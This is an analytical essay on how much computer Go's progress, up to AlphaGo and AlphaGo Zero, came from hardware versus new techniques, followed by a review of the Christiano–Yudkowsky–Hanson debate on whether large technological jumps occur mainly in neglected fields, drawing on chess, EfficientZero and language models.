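Thompson and colleagues partly accept this. When a method works only with enough computing power, they attribute the progress it produced to computing power. This is a sensible way to estimate how much the field depended on faster machines, but it credits hardware alone for gains that also required a new technique.

The data also include AlphaGo, so using the slope to judge AlphaGo's strength is circular. For programs above 9 dan professional, Thompson and colleagues used the developers' Elo figures where available. That puts AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the list, compared with 2,940 for a 9 dan professional.

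Even the older ratings are uncertain. Thompson and colleagues turn handicap games into ranks with a formula that counts four professional ranks as one stone. For MoGo's nine-stone win over Kim, the formula puts MoGo at about 2 kyu, three or four ranks below Kim's own estimate. The gap is 300 to 400 points on the Federation's scale, more than the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power.

Two quantities that both rise for decades will also look related even if neither affects the other. As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in strength with changes in computing power. The slope fell only slightly, to 208.5 Elo per tenfold increase, but computing power now accounted for just 24% of the variation in the changes in strength. They also give two inconsistent figures for the growth of computing power in Go, a hundred-billion-fold and 390-million-fold, but the slope does not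 depend on which is right. The smaller figure fits their growth rate of 94.9% a year, which would produce it in about 30 years, while the larger would take 38.

AlphaGo's later versions do not follow this pattern. Based on the slope, AlphaGo Zero should have been about 265 points weaker than AlphaGo Lee because it used a twelfth as many TPUs, but DeepMind rated it 1,446 points higher.

AlphaGo Fan's cluster would have made Zen less than two stones stronger, and probably much less, given how little Fuego and MoGo gained from their own clusters. An MCTS program had little use for the GPUs, but the cluster also had 1,202 CPUs, about 19 times as many as the 64 cores Zen had in 2015. That is a little over four doublings, or 420 Elo if each had added the full 100 points. DeepMind could have bought more CPUs instead of the GPUs, but each doubling would have cost twice as much as the last and added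 less.

### The team that MCTS never had

All this evidence is about hardware. Nobody gave 15 or 20 specialists several years to improve MCTS without neural networks, so the effect of a DeepMind-sized team on the older technique is unknown. MoGo came closest. According to *Supercomputer beats Go pro*, four people in Paris and Maastricht were working on it full time in 2008, with access to part of a supercomputer. That was a large effort for computer Go, but a team of 15 to 20 would have been about four to five times as large.

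A larger team could have assigned one group to capturing races and another to seki, and used a cluster to test each change over thousands of games and tune the program's settings automatically. Work of this kind probably produced most of the five-stone improvement between MoGo's win in 2008 and Zen's in 2012. Crazy Stone was four or five stones weaker than the best professionals in 2014, so a big team's MCTS program might have caught up with them before the end of the decade.

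The slowdown after 2012 makes that less likely, since several groups were still working on their programs. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) wrote in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that programs had greatly narrowed the gap but were still "by far weaker than the best human players". Even if extra staff had closed that gap, nothing in the history of MCTS suggests that more work on playouts would have produced, by 2017, a program as strong as AlphaGo Master, which was about 12 stones stronger than Crazy Stone.

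DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts of its design removed, and Brundage notes that it was stronger with the policy and value networks than without them. But this was a poor substitute for the missing experiment, because DeepMind had built the program around its networks and had not spent two years perfecting a version without them.

What AlphaGo's founders chose to work on is some evidence of how such an experiment would have gone. Silver had worked on MoGo, and Huang had studied the positions that MCTS programs misjudged. Few people knew better what was left to improve in the older technique. Once they had DeepMind's money, they put most of their effort into neural networks.

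## What the new technique did for small teams

Small teams began adding neural networks to their Go programs in 2015, and some improved quickly. A two-person project at Facebook reached 5 dan amateur in under a year from its start, which had taken Crazy Stone more than six years with MCTS. But no small team's program became much stronger than the best MCTS programs until after DeepMind published AlphaGo's method.

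### The move-prediction networks of 2014

Programmers had spent years training programs to predict human moves, but these programs played badly on their own, and several lost regularly to GNU Go, an old rule-based program. In December 2014, two groups working independently published neural networks that beat GNU Go easily.

Clark and Storkey (2014) were two people at the University of Edinburgh with a single graphics card. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, they separately used 81,000 professional games and 86,000 games by strong players on the KGS server, each set containing about 16.5 million positions. Their eight-layer network took four days to train and predicted 41% of the moves in the professional games and 44% in the KGS games. The previous best results were about 37% and 41%.

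Clark and Storkey kept training short by building the symmetry of the board into the network. A Go position is the same problem in mirror image, and the usual way to teach a network this is to train it on all eight versions of every position, which they estimated would take almost a month. Instead, they tied the network's adjustable numbers together so that it had to treat mirror images alike.

The network played the move with the highest probability, without looking ahead. It won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds a move. Clark and Storkey put its strength at about 4 or 5 kyu.

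The other group had Google's backing. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues used 50 GPUs to train a 12-layer network on 160,000 KGS games. The four authors came from the University of Toronto, DeepMind and Google Brain, and all later worked on AlphaGo. Their network predicted 55% of the moves, while Huang, a 6 dan amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions. Without search, the network won 97% of its games against GNU Go. It was about level with Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts a move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi ran 100,000.

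Both groups tested their networks against the same version of Fuego at ten seconds a move. The Google-backed network won 33% of its games, which made it about 200 Elo, or a little under one stone, stronger than the Edinburgh network. Fuego ran on faster processors in the Google-backed test, so the true gap was probably somewhat larger. Even so, the network that two people trained on one graphics card came fairly close to one trained on 50.

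Maddison and colleagues also found that playing strength rose steeply with prediction accuracy. A small three-layer network that predicted 37.5% of the moves won only 3% of its games against GNU Go, while a wider one that predicted 48% won 62%. Most earlier predictors were at the low end of this range, which helps explain why the approach had looked hopeless. Moving beyond the low end took a deeper network than before, but it didn't require a company's budget.

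Clark and Storkey called combining such a network with MCTS the obvious next step. Maddison and colleagues had already tried it. Their search ran on one machine with one GPU and continued its playouts while it waited for the network's output. With 100,000 playouts a move, it beat the network alone in 87% of games. Half of AlphaGo's central idea, a policy network guiding a tree search, was therefore public 13 months before DeepMind's *Nature* paper.

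### Darkforest and its rivals

Facebook's program, Darkforest, dates from May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), which used it as a component. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, started from the 2014 work and trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This hardly improved the network's accuracy on the first move, but its win rate against Pachi rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

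Tian and Zhu's network played well after about two weeks of training on four GPUs, or 56 GPU-days. DeepMind used 1,050 GPU-days to train AlphaGo's imitation network, almost 19 times as much. With longer training, Tian and Zhu's network predicted 57.1% of the moves in recent KGS games. DeepMind's best figure was 57.0%, and the smaller, faster network that AlphaGo used in matches reached 55.4%. Two people had matched DeepMind on this one component, although the test games differed.

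Tian and Zhu put their first version of Darkforest on KGS in August 2015. It played without search and settled at about 1 kyu to 1 dan. An improved network reached 3 dan, still without search. With MCTS added, Darkforest held 5 dan, running on 44 GPUs and taking 13 seconds a move. DeepMind's paper lists Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan on KGS.

Darkforest, Facebook's program, had a small team but used more GPUs than the single-machine AlphaGo, which had eight. In *Deep Zen Go* (2016), a forum thread, one user summarised an interview in which Tian called Darkforest a one-man project started from scratch, while some of Google's team had ten years of experience with Go programs. This slightly understates the help he had, since he and Zhu thank one Facebook colleague for building distributed systems and another for engineering.

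The KGS tournament of January 2016 shows that other programmers had quickly taken up networks, but that this had done little to change the order at the top. Zen won (KGS, 2016). The hardware list in *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) includes a 12-layer network for Yamashita's program Aya, running on one consumer graphics card. Aya finished behind DolBaram, which came second using 18 rented processor cores and no listed graphics chip. Darkforest came third using 64 GPUs. According to Tian and Zhu, it would have come first if a bug in its time management had not made it lose a won game to Zen. One short tournament cannot rank such programs reliably, but 64 GPUs clearly did not make Darkforest far stronger than its rivals.

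The best result by a small team before the AlphaGo paper was probably Zen's. Its experimental version, Zen19X, was briefly in the 7 dan range in January 2016, which Brundage attributes to the neural networks its programmers had reportedly added. The AlphaGo paper came out on 27 January, and training a network and fitting it into a search takes weeks, so Zen's programmers very probably worked from the 2014 papers and their own experiments.

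### AlphaGo on comparable hardware

DeepMind's tests help show what these programs lacked. Silver and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaGo and ran each version on one machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs. All the programs in the table had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with playouts and no networks | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
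| Zen | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo with value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| AlphaGo with both networks and no playouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo with both networks and playouts | 2,890 |

The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone. A policy network with playouts accounted for 487 of those points, and the value network added the other 474. Small teams had policy networks by 2015 but not value networks, so on this evidence they lacked the component responsible for about half of AlphaGo's lead.

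Small teams also gained less from the half of the technique they had, a policy network combined with playouts. Darkforest's version was a rank below Crazy Stone on KGS, while DeepMind's was two stones above it in a private tournament. Ranks on a public server are not directly comparable with tournament results, but the difference is large, and experience with search probably explains some of it, since Silver and Huang had spent years on its details. For example, Tian and Zhu tried to copy the fast move predictor that AlphaGo used in playouts. Their copy was slightly more accurate than the original, but Darkforest played worse with it than with the hand-written rules they had taken from Pachi.

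The *Nature* paper contradicts Brundage's claim that AlphaGo outperformed all existing MCTS programs even without MCTS. The policy network alone was rated 412 points below Crazy Stone and won 8% of their games. It won all its games against Zen, but they played only a handful. The self-play version of the network beat the imitation version more than 80% of the time. That is a gain of about 240 points, which would still leave it below Crazy Stone. Brundage may have been thinking of the version of AlphaGo without playouts, which did outrank every rival, but that version still searched a tree and used the value network to judge positions.

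His second claim, about the version with one GPU, is closer to the truth. DeepMind rated that version at 2,181, a little over one stone above Crazy Stone and Zen. The comparison is approximate, because DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds a move when testing it on different hardware, but gave the rival programs five.

But AlphaGo did unusually badly on one GPU, probably because one chip could not keep up with both networks. With two GPUs, its rating jumped to 2,738, and six more added only 152 points. On two, it was already more than 800 points above Crazy Stone, or about three and a half stones. The finished program could therefore beat every rival easily without a cluster, but it relied on networks that DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs.

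### Why the value network was hard to copy

People outside DeepMind had also thought of a value network. In the programmers' mailing-list thread about the paper by Silver and colleagues, one person called the value network "just amazing" and another recalled that Detlef Schmicker, an independent programmer, had tried the previous February to train a network to predict winners. Schmicker had also released a free move-prediction network in 2015.

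Training the value network took a great many games. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network can learn to recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between its prediction and the result, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

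That solution used 30 million new games between strong networks, which a company with a cluster could generate much more easily than a programmer with one graphics card. Human games were free, and in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (2017), a later thread on the same list, Schmicker mentions that the program Oakfoam by then had a value network trained on KGS games by players of 4 dan and above. A small project could now build some kind of value network without DeepMind's self-play data, but more than a year had passed since AlphaGo's paper.

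### Zen and Crazy Stone after AlphaGo's paper

In March 2016 Zen's team announced a partnership with Dwango, a Japanese company, to get the hardware it needed to train networks. Five months later, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016), Zen had a value network and held 8 dan on KGS, running on a Dwango server with four GPUs. In September it reached 9 dan, the highest rank on KGS. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) describes the program, by then called Deep Zen Go, as using the same deep-learning system as AlphaGo, and still credits it to Ojima and Kato.

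Coulom also released a neural-network edition of Crazy Stone in 2016. The network's contribution is harder to judge than in Zen's case, because DeepMind's tournament used the 2015 edition, which relied on ordinary MCTS. A dash in the table marks a gap in the records.

| Program | People | GPUs in play | Earlier KGS rank | KGS rank with networks | Drew on AlphaGo's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
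| Darkforest, early 2016 | 2 | 44 | New program | 5 dan | No |
| Zen19X, January 2016 | 2 | — | 6 dan | 7 dan, briefly | Probably not |
| Zen, August and September 2016 | 2, with Dwango's help | 4 in August | 6 dan in 2015 | 8 dan, then 9 dan | Yes |
| Crazy Stone, 2016 | 1 | — | 6 dan | — | Probably |

In November 2016 Deep Zen Go lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun, a 9 dan professional, in three games without a handicap. The European Go Federation's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* says he was widely considered the best player in the world in the 1980s and was still at a top professional level, though no longer Japan's best. The time limits were close to those in Seoul, with two hours each and then periods of 60 seconds a move, but Zen ran on much smaller hardware. According to computer-go.info, it had 44 processor cores and four GPUs, which is less than the single-machine version of AlphaGo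 had. Before the end of the year Zen, running on a single GPU, also won an even game against a 6 dan professional at 30 seconds a move.

Zen still lost to leading professionals. Mi Yuting, one of the best Chinese players, beat it in March 2017. But that July, Zen and CGI, the program from the university group in Taiwan, each won 2–0 against Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9 dan professional, according to computer-go.info. A university lab's program could therefore beat a 9 dan professional without a handicap 21 months after AlphaGo first beat a professional.

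### What AlphaGo Zero adds

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of technique replacing match compute. DeepMind rated it 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, on a twelfth as many TPUs. DeepMind's hardware tests give an idea of what the same gain would have cost without a better program. Going from 64 GPUs to 280, with CPUs in proportion, added 231 points to AlphaGo Fan, or about 108 for each doubling. If AlphaGo Lee had improved at the same rate, it would have needed

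1,446 ÷ 108 ≈ 13 doublings

or roughly 10,000 times its hardware. Even that is optimistic, because the last step in the test added much less per doubling than the earlier ones. Faster machines during the match cannot explain Zero's superiority. Nor can learning without human games explain most of it, since Master, also on four TPUs, had already gained 1,119 of those points.

Zero's simpler design also helped small teams in one respect, because they had fewer parts to build and tune. DeepMind reports that Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of self-play, but a team playing one game at a time at DeepMind's speed would have needed more than 12 years to play the same number of games. Later open-source programs such as Leela Zero divided the self-play among volunteers' computers, which made it manageable, though the total computation was still large.

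AlphaGo Zero is comparable to a small team's program only in the hardware it played on. Its results show that better networks and search can add far more strength than extra match hardware, but not that a team without DeepMind's training compute would have found or trained those networks.

### How much of the lead small teams recovered

Small teams closed little of the gap with DeepMind without AlphaGo's paper. Zen's brief rise from 6 to 7 dan amounted to about 230 points, or 18% of AlphaGo Fan's 1,250-point lead over it in DeepMind's tournament. The rise came 13 months after the 2014 papers, so neural networks had ended the slowdown in computer Go but only returned progress to about its old rate of one stone a year.

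With the paper, they recovered much more. Zen's rise from 6 dan to 9 dan is worth

3 × 230 = 690 points

or 55% of AlphaGo Fan's lead, within about eight months of publication. The true gain may be larger, because KGS has no rank above 9 dan. The match with Cho gives a second, rougher estimate. DeepMind rated Fan Hui at 2,908, and if Cho was at least as strong, Zen's one win in three games puts it at about 2,790 or higher. That would be a gain of 900 points, or 72% of the lead, though a single different result would change the estimate by hundreds of points. Zen reached something near AlphaGo Fan's level about a year after AlphaGo Fan did.

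Networks gave Zen at least 690 points on a server with four GPUs. Without networks, Zen would have gained at most about 420 points from running on AlphaGo Fan's processors. A programmer in 2016 choosing between AlphaGo's published method and its cluster would have done better with the method.

The comparison makes small teams look more capable than they were, for two reasons. Zen's programmers had Dwango's machines for training, and they knew before they started that a value network would work, because the method had just beaten a professional. Their project was therefore much less risky than DeepMind's. DeepMind had to find out how to make a value network work, including how memorised games caused trouble, and it had the resources to discard failed attempts.

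Small teams also recovered only 21% to 27% of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the 2015 version of Zen. By the end of 2016, Zen was more than 2,000 points behind Master, a wider gap than AlphaGo had opened in 2015. DeepMind's larger training budget probably explains part of this. But other programmers were also working from a description of a program that DeepMind had already replaced, because DeepMind did not publish the improvements behind its later versions until October 2017.

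## Whether such jumps are confined to neglected problems

Christiano has remarked that DeepMind could advance so far in Go because others had spent so little on it. He thinks large jumps are rare in any technology, and rarer in those that matter more and draw more money. If he is right, AlphaGo is a poor guide to progress in heavily funded fields, even if its technique was a real break from earlier methods.

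### The claim about crowded fields

Christiano thinks making anything valuable usually takes a lot of work, so a single idea seldom gets far alone. He also thinks, though less confidently, that more people try when there is more to gain. A newcomer with a clever idea in a valuable field should therefore find that others have already made most of the easy improvements.

He also argues that for most goals, a slightly worse version is easier to build than the full one. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody builds it first, so each new version beats the last by only a little. Go had intermediate versions, such as Darkforest, which reached 5 dan, and the January 2016 version of Zen, which reached 7 dan. But so few people were working on Go that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional before they reached those ranks.

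Christiano accepts that one technology sometimes replaces a quite different one, but he expects the new one to start out worse and improve until it overtakes the old. In a small field, nobody pays attention until then, so the change comes as a surprise. In a big field, he expects investors to notice earlier and put a sizeable fraction of what the old technology gets into the new one, so outsiders can watch it catch up. He thinks this happened with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Neural networks in Go look more like the small-field case. The Edinburgh network of December 2014 played at 4 or 5 kyu, far below Crazy Stone, and ten months later AlphaGo, which used the same kind of network, beat Fan Hui.

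Christiano allows one exception, for large private projects. If a team puts in 20 person-years before announcing anything, progress that was gradual to its members looks like a jump to everyone else. AlphaGo fits this well, since DeepMind put in somewhere between 14 and 40 person-years before the Lee Sedol match. Christiano thinks such surprises are becoming less common as AI grows.

The claim is about how often jumps happen, so a single jump can't refute it. Christiano thinks the chance of a jump depends on how fast the field was already improving, how many people had worked on it, and how directly they were aiming at the measure in question. The chance falls as those efforts grow but never reaches zero. He gives nuclear weapons as the most extreme jump he finds plausible, and points out that they came from a country that spent heavily on weapons. By his own rough figures, though, the United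 States accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of the total. The example is awkward for him because a small part of a very well-funded field produced one of the largest jumps on record.

### How often large jumps happen

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for large jumps in the history of technology and measured them in years ahead of trend. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a later round of the debate, reports that the group found ten large and robust jumps among 38 trends. The group looked for trends that might contain jumps, so that share probably overstates the general rate. Nuño Sempere, who tried to count without that bias, still got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, argued that the rate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

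These figures make jumps less rare than Christiano's claim might suggest, but many of the jumps occurred in measures that few people cared about. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells more than 40 kilometres high, about six times the previous record for anything man-made. Governments were spending enormous sums on weapons at the time, but not to reach greater heights, and the gun did little for the German war effort. "Neglected" therefore has to describe the measure itself, since heavy spending on the surrounding field does not rule out a jump. Playing strength in Go was a similar measure, since customers had little use for a program that could beat Lee Sedol.

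Other jumps happen when gradual progress crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell suddenly when one could first fly across without stopping, because it was far faster than any ship. More money would have brought the date forward, but the fall would still have been sudden, because an aeroplane that could fly only most of the way would have been far less useful.

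### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky doubts that the decisive idea has to come from heavily funded research. Most spending goes to work that is already profitable, and an idea that matters greatly later may, for now, only improve a score that nobody is paid to improve. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this point, because he expects very powerful AI to come from research that already attracts heavy spending.

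AlphaGo is not much help to Yudkowsky here, because DeepMind applied ideas from neural-network research, a crowded field, to computer Go, a neglected one. He needs cases in which an idea from a neglected area overturns a crowded field.

Yudkowsky offers some examples from business. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency of the year before Bitcoin had most of its design and a tenth of its transactions. These examples count against the idea that a success must follow similar attempts that did nearly as well. They are weaker evidence about how often small newcomers overturn large industries, because he chose them from among successes.

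Yudkowsky also thinks investors are less alert than Christiano's claim requires. In September 2021 markets fell on news about Evergrande, an indebted Chinese company he had been reading about for weeks. He argues that if traders with money at stake react late to public information, companies may be just as late to fund a promising line of AI research. The example is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% fall in world markets was close to noise.

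His other reply is that investment often follows an exciting result, as it may have inside DeepMind, so it is partly an effect of the jump. Weaker versions may well have existed earlier, but they weren't impressive enough for a board to spend $100 million on a larger one. Zen's partnership with Dwango fits this pattern, since it came after AlphaGo's first success.

Christiano describes much the same sequence, in which an innovation starts small, attracts money and then becomes more like an industry, with most of its effect coming in the later stages. The disagreement is over how large the gain is before the money arrives. AlphaGo Fan was about three years ahead of trend when DeepMind published, and AlphaGo's lead then grew to about eleven years. Most of the gain therefore followed the first public success, as Christiano would expect. But DeepMind made that gain alone. In a crowded field,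 rivals with similar budgets should have stayed closer, unless the work depended on a small group of people that they could not easily match by spending more. Yudkowsky thinks core research teams seldom work well with more than about 50 members, and AlphaGo's team had about 12.

### Hanson on lumps

The economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2008. When Yudkowsky claimed in 2016 that the advance in Go confirmed his side, Hanson replied that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, by which he meant single innovations that bring an unusually large gain for the effort.

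Hanson grants that a small team working in secret can make a large, sudden improvement to one product. But he argues that most of the value in most products comes from many small improvements, and that more of these come from detailed practice than from targeted research. A nation's economy combines so many products that a single innovation has little visible effect on its growth. Hanson compares a Go program to a product, and an AI that could do most kinds of mental work to a nation. On this view, AlphaGo could be a large jump made by a small team and still be ordinary for software, and it would give little reason to expect a similar jump in an AI with a far wider range of abilities.

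Hanson's argument depends on how broad a product is and Christiano's on how neglected the problem is, and a jump in Go is consistent with both. They differ more on a narrow product that attracts a lot of work, where Hanson would still allow for an occasional large jump and Christiano would be surprised by one.

One of Hanson's readers added a case from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, in which a program had also recently beaten the best human player. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo in its last year. By the reader's account, a couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest came from many smaller ones, so the largest single change was worth about a fifth of the gain. In AlphaGo Zero, two design changes added about 600 points each. Arimaa was at least as obscure as Go, so neglect does not always lead to a large single gain,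 because someone also has to find an idea that produces one.

### Where a field ends

A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the debate, objected that Christiano's prediction depends on how a field is defined. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships. A defender of the prediction can always choose the narrower field after a jump has happened. If a small group built a transformative AI with some "Technology X", the defender could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

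The objection applies to AlphaGo. About twenty people in total worked on its main rivals, so Go programs were a neglected problem. Game-playing programs in general look less neglected, because that field includes Deep Blue, and neural networks were not neglected at all. Someone could therefore count AlphaGo for or against Christiano by choosing how broadly to define the field. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar complaint about analogies. Yudkowsky compares AI to Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, while Christiano compares it to ships, computers and chess programs, and each list supports its author's view.

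Christiano answered by defining the field as a task that people care about, whatever method they use. He would be surprised if an obscure technique quickly overtook the best existing one at such a task, even one as broad as making money. This rules out the excuse about Technology X, because X would have beaten everyone else who was spending money on the same goal. Go still counts as neglected under this definition, because few people were paid to build better Go programs.

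Another commenter saw the boundary as less of a problem. Progress in a narrow field is jumpier because there are fewer projects to average over, so the claim can be a matter of degree. The size of jumps would then depend on how much effort goes into a field and how lumpy the available discoveries are. More effort makes progress smoother, but even enormous spending may not be enough if the discoveries are very lumpy. The first commenter replied that averages can hide what matters. The Manhattan Project might look like a modest step in an average of all military technologies, even though its effects were large.

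A third reply was to look at all start-ups rather than the famous ones. If start-ups as a group returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, the idea that investors pick up the available gains would be doubtful. If they returned 10% once the failures were counted, they would look like an ordinary risky investment. The objector answered that this comparison concerns the average outcome, and progress can be smooth on average even when actual events are not.

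To test the claim properly, someone would have to classify fields before knowing what happened in them. They would have to specify the task and the measure, record how many people work on the task and how much money is spent on it, and state how large a jump would count as a surprise. The sample would also have to include fields where nothing unusual followed. Hanson asked for a similar dataset of software projects, with their scope, team size and gains.

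Go would have been easy to classify as neglected at the start of 2014, when teams and sales were both tiny and the trend was known. Other problems, such as machine translation, are harder to classify. Yudkowsky asked Christiano how surprised he would be if a new company suddenly offered much better machine translation. Christiano said he would first need to learn how much Google spent on translation and earned from it. He found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. His answer was reasonable, but it shows that calling a problem "crowded" means little until somebody has looked up the figures, which companies often keep private.

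### Chess

Chess is the closest comparison to Go among heavily studied problems, and programmers had put far more work into it than into Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which runs thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. Looking at the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, it finds no jump that put programs ten or more years ahead of trend. The only jump it singles out, in 2008, put them four years ahead.

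Even that jump was partly hardware. The association moved some programs to much faster computers in the same year that Rybka 3, a greatly improved version of the leading program, arrived. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large rise, so the software improvement was real. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points at the time, which is roughly how much larger the jump was there than on the other lists. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, from January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten puts the long-run rate for chess at about 50 Elo a year. At that rate,

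4 × 50 − 120 = 80 points

remain for the software, or less than two years of progress.

This record supports Christiano, but it has two gaps. The Swedish ratings cover only programs tested on standard hardware, so they leave out Deep Blue, which ran on specialised chips and was the most concentrated investment in the history of computer chess. They therefore cannot be used to check Yudkowsky's guess that a graph of chess strength would jump a bit for Deep Blue and then level off. The ratings also come mostly from a period when chess programs kept the same basic technique of deep search and an evaluation function, so their smooth rise is weak evidence about what happens when a different technique arrives.

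The different technique arrived in December 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. Felten put Stockfish, the strongest program on his graph, at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. At 50 points of progress a year, AlphaZero was two years ahead, while AlphaGo Zero had been about eleven years ahead in Go. The same company used nearly the same method on both games, with abundant computing power, and its lead was much smaller in chess, where others had worked harder.

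The comparison is the best evidence in this area for Christiano's claim, but neglect was not the only difference between the games. Chess programs already had a good evaluation function before AlphaZero, whereas Go programs had none, so a value network had more to add in Go regardless of spending on either game. Yudkowsky also points out that DeepMind wanted a simple program that could play several games, not the strongest possible chess program.

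Chess ratings also have an upper limit. A player that errs on 1% of its moves, in games of 50 moves a side, makes one mistake every two games on average. Felten reasons that it would play half its games perfectly and so score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it no more than 200 points below perfect play. Ken Regan's research on chess errors suggested that perfect play would rate around 3,600. That was only 200 points above Stockfish, or four years of progress, so no program could have been ten years ahead in 2017. By these figures, AlphaZero's lead was only half of those 200 points, so the limit does not fully explain why the lead was modest.

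All of these ratings are rough. One of Felten's readers complained that Stockfish had played AlphaZero without its opening and endgame tables and with a fixed one minute per move. Another, an experienced correspondence player, doubted that programs were so close to perfection. Felten thought AlphaZero needed more testing.

In 2020, Stockfish's own programmers added a small neural network for judging positions. This change would be a useful second test, but AI Impacts stopped its series two years too early to include it. In September 2021, Christiano said he did not know how large the effect was, because the latest rating he had seen came from an early version of the network. He would have needed at least one more data point to tell a jump from the usual yearly gain.

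### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in AI research: EfficientZero, a program from researchers outside DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. It built on MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict how a game will unfold instead of being given the rules. On a standard test of learning from little data, EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky said the result, if it held up, contradicted Christiano's view in frontier AI research, on a project where DeepMind had made a substantial effort.

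He did not think the score was the right measure. He wanted to know how much more play the earlier programs would have needed to do equally well. The writer Gwern estimated that the best version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Christiano suspected that the true factor was larger, but he argued that even a factor of four had to be set against earlier progress. He guessed that the best method had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next. Those two years average

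√(4 × 2) ≈ 2.8 times a year

At that rate a fourfold gain takes 16 months. If EfficientZero came a year after the previous best, it was about four months ahead of trend. Even the tenfold gain that Yudkowsky had mentioned as a possibility would have put it only about 15 months ahead.

Christiano also denied that the field was crowded. People had been working on this test for only about two years. DeepMind had not aimed MuZero at it, and the best program of late 2020 had come from a much smaller academic group. That program predicted the game in more detail than MuZero but did not use tree search. EfficientZero largely combined the two approaches, and Christiano thought an academic in the area would have expected this to work well. Beth Barnes, another participant, called EfficientZero's main addition super obvious and recalled people discussing it around 2018.

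Neglect would explain why nobody made an obvious improvement for three years. But the delay could also support Yudkowsky's view, because if DeepMind, with all its money, had missed such a gain in a line of research it had started, other companies might miss larger ones. Richard Ngo, a fellow participant, made the same argument, noting that DeepMind appeared to regard both Atari games and learning from little data as steps towards general AI. Christiano replied that learning a game in two hours was not an interesting problem even within that area, and thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind agreed.

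He said what would have counted against his view. If DeepMind had tried as hard as the outside team and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress. He would also have been really surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial for robots, which much larger teams were working on. By these standards EfficientZero was weak evidence against his view, but it gave the view little support either, because he judged how crowded the field was only after Yudkowsky had brought up the result.

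### Language models

In the same exchange, Christiano ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from little data, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He thought even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. His most confident predictions were about fields with even more money in them, as language modelling has had since 2021.

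He saw the effect of crowding in the size of new ideas. By 2021, he said, an innovation in deep learning was increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in the size of a model, and big surprises were getting fewer. Suppose that an innovation is worth a doubling in size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, had about 100 times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2, from February 2019. At that pace, a doubling took

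15 × log 2 ÷ log 100 ≈ 2.3 months

An innovation of that size would put a language model about two months ahead of trend. Putting it a year ahead would take an innovation equivalent to a 40-fold increase in the model's size. In the older Go programs, doubling the computing power added about 100 Elo, which was six months of progress.

The calculation is only an illustration, because companies could not keep making models 100 times larger every 15 months, and size is not the same as ability. But it shows a problem with measuring jumps in years ahead of trend. When spending makes the trend steeper, the same gain equals less time. A gain of 600 Elo put AlphaGo Zero three years ahead at the old rate of progress in Go, but five months ahead at DeepMind's own pace of about 120 points a month. Part of what Christiano observes in crowded fields may therefore come from measuring jumps in years. A five-month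 lead can still be decisive, since a program 600 points behind would win about three games in a hundred.

Christiano's other version of the claim, that jumps should not account for most of the total progress in a crowded field, avoids this problem. Go programs gained about a stone a year between 1980 and 2012, or about 32 stones in total. They gained another 14 by 2017, and the nine of those that were beyond the trend are about 20% of the total gain. In chess, the 2008 jump was equal to four extra years of progress, about 12% of the 34 years on record. Go still had the larger jump, but the two games look more alike by this measure than when eleven years of progress are compared with four. Even in Go, a neglected problem, most of the progress was gradual.

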